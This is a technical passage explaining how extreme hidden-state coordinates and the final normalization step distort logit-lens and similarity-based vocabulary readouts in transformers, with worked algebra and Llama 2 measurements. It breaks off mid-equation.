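# How outlier dimensions, massive activations and layer normalization distort vocabulary readouts of transformer hidden states

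## Hidden states, normalization and vocabulary readouts

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. It changes that list layer by layer until it can score every possible next token. People can't read the intermediate numbers directly, so researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside such networks, often translate them back into words. A popular method is to apply the model's own output step at an earlier layer. How far to trust the resulting words depends partly on a few numbers in the list that are far larger than the rest, and on a rescaling step just before the output.

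### The running sum

The list of numbers for one token is its *hidden state*, also known as the residual stream. Write it as a vector $h$ with $d$ coordinates; in the largest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, $d$ is 1,600. Each layer contains two blocks. An attention block brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward block works on each position separately. Neither overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, the state after layer $\ell$ is a running sum:

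$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's embedding, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in layer $k$. A large value that an early block adds to one coordinate stays there until a later block cancels it.

In most recent models, each block reads a normalized copy of $h$ rather than $h$ itself. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes this *pre-norm* design in the Llama family of open models. Each block computes on the copy and adds the result to the original, so $h$ becomes $h + F(\text{norm}(h))$. Nothing limits the size of this sum, so single coordinates can grow very large while every block still receives input of a standard size.

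After the last layer, $L$, the model normalizes once more (the *final normalization*) and multiplies by the *unembedding matrix* $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, 50,257 of them in GPT-2:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_L)$$

A *logit* is the score of one token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

### Two kinds of normalization

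The older kind is LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + b$$

The symbols $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the vector's $d$ coordinates, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The *gain* $g$ and the *bias* $b$ are vectors learned in training, and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, describes these steps geometrically. Subtracting the mean projects the vector onto the plane where all coordinates sum to zero. The division then puts it very close to a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$. The gain stretches that sphere along the coordinate axes, and the bias shifts it.

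RMSNorm leaves out the mean and, usually, the bias:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\text{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed RMSNorm on the hypothesis that LayerNorm's benefit comes from rescaling rather than re-centering. Models with RMSNorm performed about as well as those with LayerNorm and ran 7 to 64% faster. Llama uses RMSNorm.

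The output of RMSNorm depends on the direction of $h$ but not its length, so doubling every coordinate leaves the output unchanged. Each coordinate also affects the output of all the others, because RMSNorm divides every coordinate by the root mean square of the whole vector. For example, with a gain of one everywhere, the state (2, −2, 2, −2) has a root mean square of 2, and the output is (1, −1, 1, −1). If the last coordinate is changed to −200, the root mean square rises to about 100 and the output is roughly (0.02, −0.02, 0.02, −2). The first three outputs are now about fifty times smaller, even though their inputs did not change.

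### The logit lens and its relatives

A *vocabulary readout* is any method that turns a hidden state into scores or a ranking over vocabulary tokens. The best known, the *logit lens*, comes from a blog post. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took the output step of GPT-2 and applied it to the states of earlier layers:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

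The first plots showed the 48-layer GPT-2 processing part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Each plot was a grid of token positions by layers, and each cell showed the top-scoring token. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, later layers gave tokens of the right part of speech or register, and the layers after those gave sensible continuations. After "an aut", for instance, the readout was "oreceptor" before it became "oregressive". The model's final top token usually ranked high by the middle layers, but when a passage called for a repeat of the word "plasma", that word reached the top only in the last few layers.

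The input token almost never ranked first in readouts from the early layers. This puzzled nostalgebraist, who had expected early layers to resemble the input and late layers the output. According to an addendum, however, the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000 tokens.

According to the post, the lens works because a network built from additions tends to keep the same coordinates from layer to layer, and because training with a penalty on large weights favors many small changes over a few big ones. Neither tendency is guaranteed. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same predictions, but the lens would then be useless. The post also warned that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

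*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) writes the true logits as $W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell + \text{all later updates})$ and describes the logit lens as setting the later updates to zero. This has little effect if those updates are small and average out. But if a late block always subtracts the same large number from the same coordinate, the lens reads the state before that subtraction, and the final normalization receives a kind of input it did not receive in training.

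The logit lens formula varies between publications. nostalgebraist's plots used states after normalization but before the learned gain and bias. Belrose and colleagues apply the whole of LayerNorm. Barez and colleagues write the logit lens as $W_U h_\ell$, omitting normalization from their notation for simplicity. Under RMSNorm, dropping only the division changes the probabilities but does not change the token ranking. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains why for a related lens: the denominator is positive and the same for every token. Dropping the gain can change the ranking as well, because the gain multiplies each coordinate by a different number.

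The logit lens works poorly on several later models, and two successors try to repair it. Both address *representational drift*, the gradual change across layers in how a model encodes the same information. The *tuned lens* of Belrose and colleagues computes $W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + c_\ell)$, with a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $c_\ell$ for each layer, trained to match the model's final output distribution. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, introduced by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, computes $W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$, where $J_\ell$ is the average derivative of the final hidden states, at the same and later positions, with respect to the state at layer $\ell$. Gurnee and colleagues average over a thousand prompts to capture what a state generally disposes the model to output, rather than its effect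 in one context. Both lenses transform the hidden state but leave the final normalization and $W_U$ unchanged, so a problem in that last step can affect them too.

### Reading by similarity

The other family of readouts compares a hidden state with vectors whose meaning is already known, such as the states or embeddings of particular words, and reports the closest. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

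$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) writes cosine similarity as a sum over coordinates because each term is then one coordinate's contribution, and one term can outweigh all the rest. Researchers have used cosine similarity to compare models with human judgments of word similarity, to look for social bias, and to score generated text.

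If hidden states pointed evenly in all directions, those of two randomly chosen words would have an average cosine similarity of zero. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found an average of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and close to 1 in its last layer. This tendency to point the same way is called *anisotropy*. GPT-2 predicts words well, which would be hard to explain if its last layer barely distinguished between words, as a similarity close to 1 suggests.

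The two families are more closely related than they appear. Under RMSNorm, with the gain multiplied into the unembedding matrix, the logit of a token whose row in that matrix is $w$ equals $\sqrt{d}\,\|w\|\cos(h, w)$. The logit lens therefore computes the cosine similarity between $h$ and every row, weighted by the row's norm.

### Three kinds of extreme value

Publications on "outliers" in transformers describe at least three different things.

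An *outlier dimension*, or rogue dimension, is a coordinate with an unusually large mean or variance across most tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few of these, often one to three, dominated cosine similarity in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. The same coordinates had far less influence on the models' predictions.

A *massive activation* is a very large value in one coordinate at one token position. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024; a different Sun from the 2026 paper) loosely define it as a value whose magnitude is above 100 and around a thousand or more times the median of the hidden state. Such values occur at very few tokens, typically the first one or a punctuation mark. To check that massive activations are distinct from outlier dimensions, they also searched two Llama 2 models for coordinates that are large across many tokens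 and layers. They found 10 in one model and 25 in the other, and none of them carried massive activations.

*Last-layer outlier dimensions* are outlier dimensions in the final layer, where they directly affect the model's prediction. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ran 50,000 text fragments through each of eight models and counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value was among the most extreme 1% of values in that layer. Most of these dimensions were not outliers in earlier layers. In most of the models, the last-layer outliers raise the scores of frequent words such as "the". A search of the same last layers found no massive activations.

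The names for outlier dimensions and massive activations are inconsistent across papers. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the terms used in seven papers. One uses "normal outlier" and "massive outlier", another uses "channel-wise outlier" and "token-wise outlier", and a third uses "outlier" for both.

Massive activations are closely associated with *attention sinks*. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. An attention head's weights over the available tokens must sum to one, even when none of those tokens is useful to the head. A sink token absorbs the spare weight while contributing almost nothing to the result. Sinks and massive activations often occur on the same tokens, but Sun and colleagues could suppress either one without losing the other.

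The three kinds of extreme value can distort a grid of decoded words in different ways. The model adds massive activations in its early layers and cancels them in its last few, so they normally don't reach the final normalization. A logit lens at a middle layer does pass them through that normalization, but they occur at only a few positions. An ordinary outlier dimension is present at nearly every token and could affect the whole grid. Most last-layer outlier dimensions are not yet extreme in the middle layers, so a readout there lacks something that the real output relies on.

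### The question and the evidence

The list of words that a readout gives for a hidden state may partly reflect what the state encodes about the text, and partly a few extreme coordinates or the rescaling they cause. How much each contributes may differ between the order of the words and their probabilities, and between a logit lens and a cosine comparison. A separate and more familiar concern, which Barez and colleagues stress, is that the model may not use the information a lens can decode.

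Measurements of released models show which coordinates are extreme, and at which layers and tokens, but not whether those coordinates distort a readout. Even an enormous coordinate may barely move the logits if the unembedding matrix has small entries there. Spectral analysis partly addresses this by separating the directions the matrix amplifies from those it reduces to almost nothing. Similarity tests remove or rescale the extreme coordinates and check whether the nearest neighbors change, which gives direct evidence about cosine readouts but only indirect evidence about the logit lens. Ablation experiments set coordinates to fixed values and rerun the model. They show what the model's performance depends on, but a readout may depend on something else. The choice of value also matters. Sun and colleagues severely damaged a model by setting its massive activations to zero, but did no harm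 by setting them to their averages. Head-to-head comparisons of lenses measure the readouts themselves, but a trained map can correct for extreme coordinates and representational drift at once, so a better score does not show which of them caused the distortion. The closest thing to a clean test is a model trained or altered so that the extreme values never form, provided that little else about the model has changed.

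## What the algebra of the final normalization predicts

Much of what an extreme coordinate can do to a vocabulary readout follows from the normalization formula, before anyone measures a model. Take a hidden state with one large coordinate and write it as

$$h = a\,e_j + r$$

Here $a$ is the large value, $e_j$ is the vector with a one at coordinate $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and $r$ holds all the other coordinates. We call $r$ the content, although some of it may be unrelated to the text.

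### One large coordinate under RMSNorm

Fold the gain into the unembedding matrix, as Sun and colleagues also do in their 2026 description of Llama, and write $u_{v,i} = g_i W_{v,i}$ for the merged entry of token $v$ at coordinate $i$. Write $\rho = \|r\|/\sqrt{d}$ for the root mean square that the state would have if the large coordinate were zero. Leaving out the tiny constant $\varepsilon$, the logit of token $v$ is

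$$z_v = \frac{a\,u_{v,j}}{s} + \frac{u_v \cdot r}{s}, \qquad s = \text{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{a^2}{d} + \rho^2}$$

Without the large coordinate, the logit would be $u_v \cdot r/\rho$. The large coordinate therefore makes two changes. It adds a term that raises or lowers each token according to that token's entry in column $j$, whatever the text is about. Call this *redirection*. It also puts $s$ in the denominator where $\rho$ would have been, which makes the content term smaller by the factor

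$$\frac{s}{\rho} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{a^2}{d\,\rho^2}}$$

Call this *flattening*.

Redirection can reorder the tokens. Token $v$ ranks above token $w$ when

$$a\,(u_{v,j} - u_{w,j}) + (u_v - u_w)\cdot r > 0$$

The shared denominator cancels, so the division does not cause redirection. If anything, it limits redirection. Sun and colleagues prove that no coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{d}$ after RMSNorm and before the gain, however large it was originally. With 4,096 coordinates, the limit is 64.

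Flattening, by contrast, comes entirely from the division and does not by itself change the order of the tokens. It lowers confidence, as a higher sampling temperature does. A token that leads a rival by 5 logits is about 148 times as probable. If flattening divides that lead by ten, the token is only 1.6 times as probable, though it still ranks higher.

Both effects become serious at roughly the same size of $a$. Suppose the content spreads evenly over its coordinates and column $j$ of the merged matrix varies across tokens about as much as any other column. The redirection term then matches the content term in spread when $|a| = \sqrt{d}\,\rho$, which is 64 times the typical coordinate when there are 4,096 coordinates. At that point the flattening factor is only $\sqrt{2}$. A coordinate ten times the typical size flattens the readout by about 1% and adds a spread about a sixth as large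 as the content's. An ordinary outlier dimension would thus have to be very large, or have an unusual column, to spoil a readout by itself, but several could spoil it together.

### A token from Llama 2

Massive activations are far above that threshold. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 4,096 coordinates, Sun and colleagues (2024) averaged over 100 sequences and found two massive activations with means of about 2,557 and −1,507. The example below puts both on one token. It also needs a root mean square for the remaining coordinates, and 0.4 is an assumption. The paper gives a median magnitude of 0.2 and puts the top 10% of magnitudes at 0.6. A bell curve with those figures would have a root mean square between 0.30 and 0.37, and 0.4 allows for slightly heavier tails. Then

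$$\text{RMS}(h) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2557^2 + 1507^2}{4096} + 0.4^2} \approx 46$$

The same calculation works for a second pair of values. For one short prompt, Sun and colleagues list 802 and 477 as the third and fourth largest magnitudes, presumably from the same two coordinates at the first period.

| Token | Root mean square | Large coordinates after RMSNorm (magnitude) | Typical coordinate after RMSNorm | Content shrinks by |
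|---|---|---|---|---|
| No massive activations | 0.4 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Values of 802 and 477 | 15 | 55 and 33 | 0.027 | 36 |
| Values of 2,557 and −1,507 | 46 | 55 and 32 | 0.009 | 116 |

In the bottom row, the two large coordinates account for more than 99.99% of the vector's squared length.

The two affected tokens differ threefold in raw size, yet their large coordinates are almost identical after normalization because the ratio between those coordinates is nearly the same in both tokens (about 1.7). In their 2026 paper, Sun and colleagues report that massive activations generally keep nearly fixed ratios from token to token, so RMSNorm maps different tokens with such activations to almost the same vector. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity between these tokens approaches 1 once the activations have formed. They studied the inputs to attention blocks, but a logit lens applies the same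 division, so it should produce nearly the same scores at every such token in the middle layers, whether the token is a period or the first word of a poem.

The factor of 116 depends heavily on the assumed value of 0.4. Doubling that value to 0.8 halves the factor to 58. A third large coordinate would reduce it even more. The fifth-largest value in the same short prompt was 157, and if it also occurred at this token, the rest of the state would have a root mean square of about 2.5 and the two massive activations would shrink the rest only 19-fold.

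### When only confidence suffers

Redirection vanishes if column $j$ of the merged matrix has the same entry for every token. Dimension $j$ then adds the same number to every logit, which changes neither their order nor the probabilities. The simplest case is a column near zero, either because the gain at $j$ is tiny or the unembedding matrix has small entries there.

The "near zero" condition is strict at Llama 2's scale. Under the same even-spread assumption, column $j$ would have to vary about a hundredth as much as a typical column just to bring the larger massive activation's contribution down to the size of the content's. Spectral analysis of the unembedding matrix can show whether real massive activations meet this condition.

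If they do, the readout ranks tokens in the same order but loses nearly all its confidence. A token that would have led the vocabulary average by 15 logits now leads by 0.13. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens like Llama 2's, the top token would then have a probability only slightly above 1 in 32,000. A grid that prints only the top tokens would look normal, but a plot of probabilities from the same states would suggest that they contain almost no information.

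A redirected readout, by contrast, can look confident. RMSNorm scales every state to the same length before applying the gain, so if column $j$ is ordinary, the logits spread about as widely as usual. The distortion then shows up as the same words, with nearly the same probabilities, at positions that have little in common.

### The mean and the bias in LayerNorm

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which, unlike RMSNorm, subtracts the mean and adds a learned bias. *LENS* (2026), a paper on replacing normalization layers, rewrites LayerNorm as a multiplier times the state plus an offset. The offset combines the bias with a term from the subtracted mean, and it is zero under RMSNorm.

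The mean subtraction spreads the large coordinate over all the others. If the content averages zero, the mean of $h$ is $a/d$, and LayerNorm lowers every other coordinate by that amount. For a single value of 2,557 among 4,096 coordinates, the shift is 0.62, more than the 0.4 assumed above for a typical coordinate. (Llama itself subtracts no mean, so this borrows its numbers only for scale.) The effect on the logits is milder than that sounds. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the state and $\bar{u}_v$ for the average of token $v$'s merged entries, the full logit is

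$$z_v = \frac{a\,(u_{v,j} - \bar{u}_v) + (u_v - \bar{u}_v\mathbf{1})\cdot r}{\sigma} + W_v \cdot b$$

The spread-out part therefore affects the ranking only through differences between tokens in $\bar{u}_v$, which is usually small because it averages thousands of positive and negative entries. The formula also shows that subtracting the mean is equivalent to a fixed change in the matrix. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) also explains that researchers can fold the mean subtraction, gain and bias into neighboring weights, but not the division.

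The last term, $W_v \cdot b$, matters more. It does not depend on the hidden state and is added after the division, so it stays the same size as flattening shrinks the content. Suppose the content favors "doctor" over "the" by 6 logits and the bias favors "the" by 0.5. An ordinary readout puts "doctor" ahead by 5.5. If the content shrinks 12-fold, the two tokens tie, and if it shrinks further, "the" wins. Flattening is therefore guaranteed to preserve the token order only when there is no bias. With a bias, a badly flattened state gives the ranking of $W_U b$ when column $j$ is near zero. That ranking is fixed in training and independent of the prompt. Experiments with the Jacobian lens have measured how closely such a ranking follows word frequency.

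This prediction applies to GPT-2 and other models with a LayerNorm bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names Llama, Mistral and Qwen as families that use RMSNorm instead. In GPT-2, the predicted effect is most likely to appear at the first position and the end-of-text token, where Baroni and colleagues found consistently higher variance than elsewhere.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested a logit lens with and without normalization biases on the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Its network normalizes the running sum itself after every addition. To read an early layer, they set the outputs of all later blocks to zero and passed the state through the remaining normalizations, recomputing the means and standard deviations, keeping the gains and dropping the biases. Putting the biases back changed the share of puzzles solved by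 at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. Biases can evidently have little effect in a working lens, but a chess network is poor evidence about language-model states with massive activations.

### Omitting or swapping the normalization

Only some measurements depend on whether and how a lens normalizes the hidden state. Lenses usually apply the final normalization in full, as *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) does with the tuned lens and *TriLens* (2026) does with the logit lens.

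*TriLens* detects hallucinations from the entropy of the decoded distribution, which measures how evenly the probability spreads over the vocabulary. Flattening directly raises this entropy. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens the maximum is about 10.4 nats, and a strongly flattened state approaches that value whatever it encodes. *TriLens* also decodes the separate outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks, with the same final normalization. This puts the outputs on one scale, but it gives an output that adds almost nothing to the running sum the same length as one that dominates it. The few early feed-forward blocks that create the massive activations should give some of the most redirected readings in the network.

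Other papers omit the normalization. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) writes the logit lens as $W_U h_\ell$ and uses it to predict whether a model's answer is correct. One of its measures, the rank of the output token, does not depend on the division, though the missing gain can still alter it. Other measures, such as entropy and cross-entropy, change with the length of the hidden state. Without the division, a coordinate of 2,557 contributes about 77 logits through a matrix entry of only 0.03, enough to give nearly all the probability to a handful of tokens. With RMSNorm, it would contribute less than 2. A classifier trained on these measures still predicted correctness with about 75% accuracy or better. That is useful, but a classifier can exploit any consistent signal, including the length of the state, so its accuracy does not show that the decoded words are reliable.

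Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, used only ranks. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B to triage patient messages and tracked words such as "ambulance" and "emergency" through its layers with a logit lens, again written without normalization. At layer 22 of 28, the mean rank of these words was 103,081 in cases where the model caught the hazard and 103,984 where it missed it, out of 152,064 tokens. Random ordering would give a mean rank near 76,000. The reported effect size of 1.39 implies that the ranks also varied little from case to case, with a standard deviation of only about 650 places.

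Basu and colleagues conclude that the model handles hazards through distributed representations and not through explicit token predictions. But a readout would also give worse-than-chance ranks that barely vary if a large component common to all the prompts determined the order. Extreme coordinates could be that component, and leaving out the gain could exaggerate them. The component could also come from representational drift, or from applying the lens to the last token of prompts built from one template, and the ranks are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

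A third choice is to use the normalization of the layer being read. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) does this to study why models miscount letters. Under RMSNorm the division depends only on the state, so the swap changes only the gains. It reduces redirection if the layer's own gain is small at coordinate $j$ and worsens it if that gain is large. The paper's main finding is that the last layers suppress the correct count. The lens curve alone is weak evidence for this, because a change of gains from one reading to the next can look like a change in the model's prediction. The paper also uses activation patching, which copies states from one run of the model into another and measures the real output, so that test does not depend on the choice of gains.

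### Freezing the scale

*Direct logit attribution* measures how much a single attention head or feed-forward block contributed to a logit. The hidden state is a sum of these components' outputs, but the logit is not a simple sum of separate contributions, because the final normalization divides by a scale $s$ that depends on the whole hidden state. The standard solution, which *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes for a model trained on the board game Othello, is to record $s$ from the original run and treat it as a constant. Under RMSNorm, each component output $c$ then contributes $u_v \cdot c/s$, and the contributions add up exactly to the original logit.

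The share is not the change that would follow from removing the component, because removal also changes the scale from $s$ to some new value $s'$:

$$z_v(h) - z_v(h - c) = \frac{u_v \cdot c}{s} + u_v \cdot (h - c)\left(\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{s'}\right)$$

Attribution with a frozen scale keeps only the first term, but extreme coordinates make the second very large. If a component writes only the two massive activations of the Llama 2 example, and their columns in the merged matrix are zero, its attributed share of every logit is zero. Yet removing it just before the readout would multiply every logit by 116.

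The omitted term is large even in ordinary cases. Baroni and colleagues compared the frozen-scale attribution with the true direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The attribution differed from the true effect by an average of 49% of that effect's size. In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the error was zero.

The omitted term can even reverse the sign. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examines a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M. The attention and feed-forward blocks of each layer in this model run in parallel, so removing the head affects only the final LayerNorm's computation downstream. The head contributes positively to the correct answer, but setting its output to zero can widen the correct answer's lead, because the shorter hidden state has a smaller LayerNorm denominator,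 which scales up the remaining contributions.

Some researchers freeze the scale to exclude this compensation. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that ordinary gradients underrate a component because shrinking it makes the normalization amplify all the others, so they hold the scale constant while computing gradients. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows the benefit in GPT-2 Small, where it looks for backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the heads that normally do a task. Holding the scale at its recorded value raised the score for identifying documented backups among other components from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect. The backups kept 81% of their growth, so most of it was not a side effect of rescaling. Fixing the mean as well gave 0.978, a small difference consistent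 with the mean's modest role in the formula.

Attribution with a frozen final scale also leaves out everything that happens between a component and the output. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) reports two components, one in Qwen 2.5 and one in Llama 3.2, whose frozen-scale attribution has the opposite sign to their measured net effect on later computation. Freezing the final denominator when measuring the net effect did not change its sign in either model, which suggests that the final rescaling is not the main cause of the disagreement.

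Freezing the denominator can also separate the effect of losing the large coordinates from the effect of the rescaling that follows. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that set the four largest coordinates to zero at the inputs to the full-attention blocks. Recomputing the denominator enlarged the remaining coordinates, while keeping the old one left them at their original size. In a model with 340 million parameters, average accuracy on four question-answering and extraction tasks fell from 28.9% to 4.5% with the recomputed denominator, but only to 15.2% with the old one. Much of the damage in this model therefore came from enlarging the remaining coordinates. A model with 1.3 billion parameters showed the opposite pattern, with 22.3% accuracy under the old denominator and 28.9% under the recomputed one. The experiment changed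 inputs to attention blocks, not vocabulary readouts, but its results are a reason to check how rescaling affects the remaining coordinates before correcting a readout by deleting its largest ones.

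## Measurements of extreme values in released models

In the Llama 2 example, one token's content shrank about a hundredfold while the content of the surrounding tokens did not. How often this affects a logit lens depends on the model, the position and the layer. It is fairly predictable from recorded hidden states and weights, because massive activations occur at the same few coordinates, at a small class of tokens and over a fixed range of layers.

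### Sizes, coordinates and tokens

Sun and colleagues (2024) fed short sentences to three open models and ranked the magnitudes in one hidden state from each model across all token positions.

| Model | Five largest magnitudes | Top 1% | Median | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477; 157 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264; 781; 51; 50.5; 47 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 |
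| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468; 303 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 |

Only four of the roughly 40,000 values in the Llama 2 7B state are massive activations, and Llama 2 13B has two. The largest massive activation that the paper mentions is in Llama 2 70B and exceeds 15,000. If the top two values occur at the same token, then by the method of the earlier example, all other values at that token shrink roughly 30-fold in Llama 2 13B and 200-fold in Mixtral.

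Massive activations hardly vary with the text. Over 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens, the standard deviation of the largest one was about 6% of its mean in Llama 2 7B and 1% in Llama 2 13B. For a coordinate of median size, the standard deviation was larger than the mean. If massive activations redirect the readout, they should therefore favor the same words in every prompt.

The tokens with massive activations differ by model. In Llama 2 13B, MPT and GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the starting token. In Llama 2 7B, they also occur at the first period or line break. In Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Falcon 40B and Phi-2, they also occur at other delimiters and at words with little meaning, such as "and", "from" and "of". A lens grid for Llama 2 13B thus has one suspect column, while a grid for Mistral 7B may have several. Many studies decode only the last token of a prompt, which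 avoids the problem in Llama 2 13B. But if the only period in a prompt to Llama 2 7B is the last token, that token has massive activations, as in the earlier example.

Sun and colleagues found no overlap between massive activations and ordinary outlier dimensions in Llama 2. They used a definition from Tim Dettmers and colleagues, who studied such outliers in 2022 because they make it hard to store models at low precision. A coordinate counts as an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeds 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and at more than 6% of the tokens; Sun and colleagues required this in more than 90 of 100 sequences. The definition largely explains the result, because a coordinate that is enormous at two tokens out of 4,096 falls far short of 6%. The search therefore mainly shows that the massive coordinates are unremarkable at other tokens.

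Smaller outliers could still do more harm to a whole grid. A value of 6 is about 15 times the typical coordinate assumed earlier for Llama 2 7B. By the same algebra, ten coordinates of that size on one token would flatten the readout by only about 25%, but they would add a pattern to the logits whose spread is about three-quarters that of the content. That estimate assumes that the columns for these coordinates in the merged matrix are ordinary.

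A list of the coordinates with massive activations in one model does not carry over to the next. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds and found no overlap among the three largest coordinates at the sink token. These were 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the last. In the run they followed through training, the eventual top three were in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Later fine-tuning seldom changes them. Sun and colleagues found nearly the same values and positions in the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral as in the base models, although massive activations disappeared from the line break in the instruction-tuned Mixtral. Mistral 7B and Mixtral share coordinate 2070, which Sun and colleagues took as a hint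 that Mixtral started from Mistral's weights.

McClendon and colleagues note that the usual threshold of 100 for massive activations misses the same pattern in small models, where it appears at lower values. In a model with 51 million parameters, setting the largest coordinate of the sink token to zero changed that token's root mean square by only about 5%, since many other coordinates were also large. In Llama 2 7B, removing the larger of the two massive activations would cut the token's root mean square by about half. A correction that targets one or two coordinates might therefore work in a large model but have little effect in a small one.

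### From the early jump to the late cancellation

Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the three largest magnitudes through Llama and Qwen models. In every model, the values jumped in an early layer, stayed almost level through the middle of the network and fell back near the end. They call the blocks that add the extreme values *step-up blocks* and those that remove them *step-down blocks*. They number attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so the table below converts their block numbers to layer numbers.

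| Model | Layers | Step-up | Step-down | Layer outputs with the full values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 | 2–30 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39–40 | 4–38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4–5 | 27–28 | 5–26 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45–48 | 5–44 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35–36 | 7–34 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 | 7–39 |

In Llama 3 8B, the feed-forward block of the last layer cancels the massive activations, so every readout between the jump and the end of the network includes them. All the step-up blocks in the table are feed-forward blocks. Between the jump and the cancellation, the massive activations stay nearly constant because the blocks there write values to the same coordinates that are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

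Sun and colleagues describe the extreme values as disappearing abruptly near the final layers, whereas *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the outliers of Llama 2 7B as vanishing progressively. The 2024 paper shows nearly constant values up to layer 30, the 2026 paper places the cancellation in layer 31, and An and colleagues found extreme weights in the feed-forward blocks of the last two layers. Both descriptions would fit if most of the cancellation happened in layer 31 and the rest in layer 32.

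At any layer from 2 to 30 of Llama 2 7B, a logit lens passes massive activations to the final normalization that a late block would have cancelled. Averaging over prompts does not remove this error, because the missing update has the same sign and nearly the same size for every prompt. The final gain and the unembedding matrix never received values of this size during training, so they were not directly trained to be insensitive to these coordinates.

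At an affected token, the lens might show the same odd words through the middle layers and sensible ones only in the last layer or two. Someone reading the plot could mistake this change for the point where the model forms its prediction, when it is partly due to the removal of two large activations. Affected tokens distort a study's averages more when prompts are short, since two of them make up a fifth of a ten-token prompt but a negligible part of a 4,096-token sequence.

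### How a feed-forward block creates them

A feed-forward block in Llama computes

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

Here $x$ is the normalized hidden state, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that, for tokens about to receive massive activations in Llama 2 7B, SiLU changes its input very little. The block then multiplies two linear functions of $x$ together, so its output at coordinate $k$ is quadratic in $x$:

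$$\text{FFN}(x)_k \approx x^\top S_k\,x \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\,d\,\cos^2(s, x)$$

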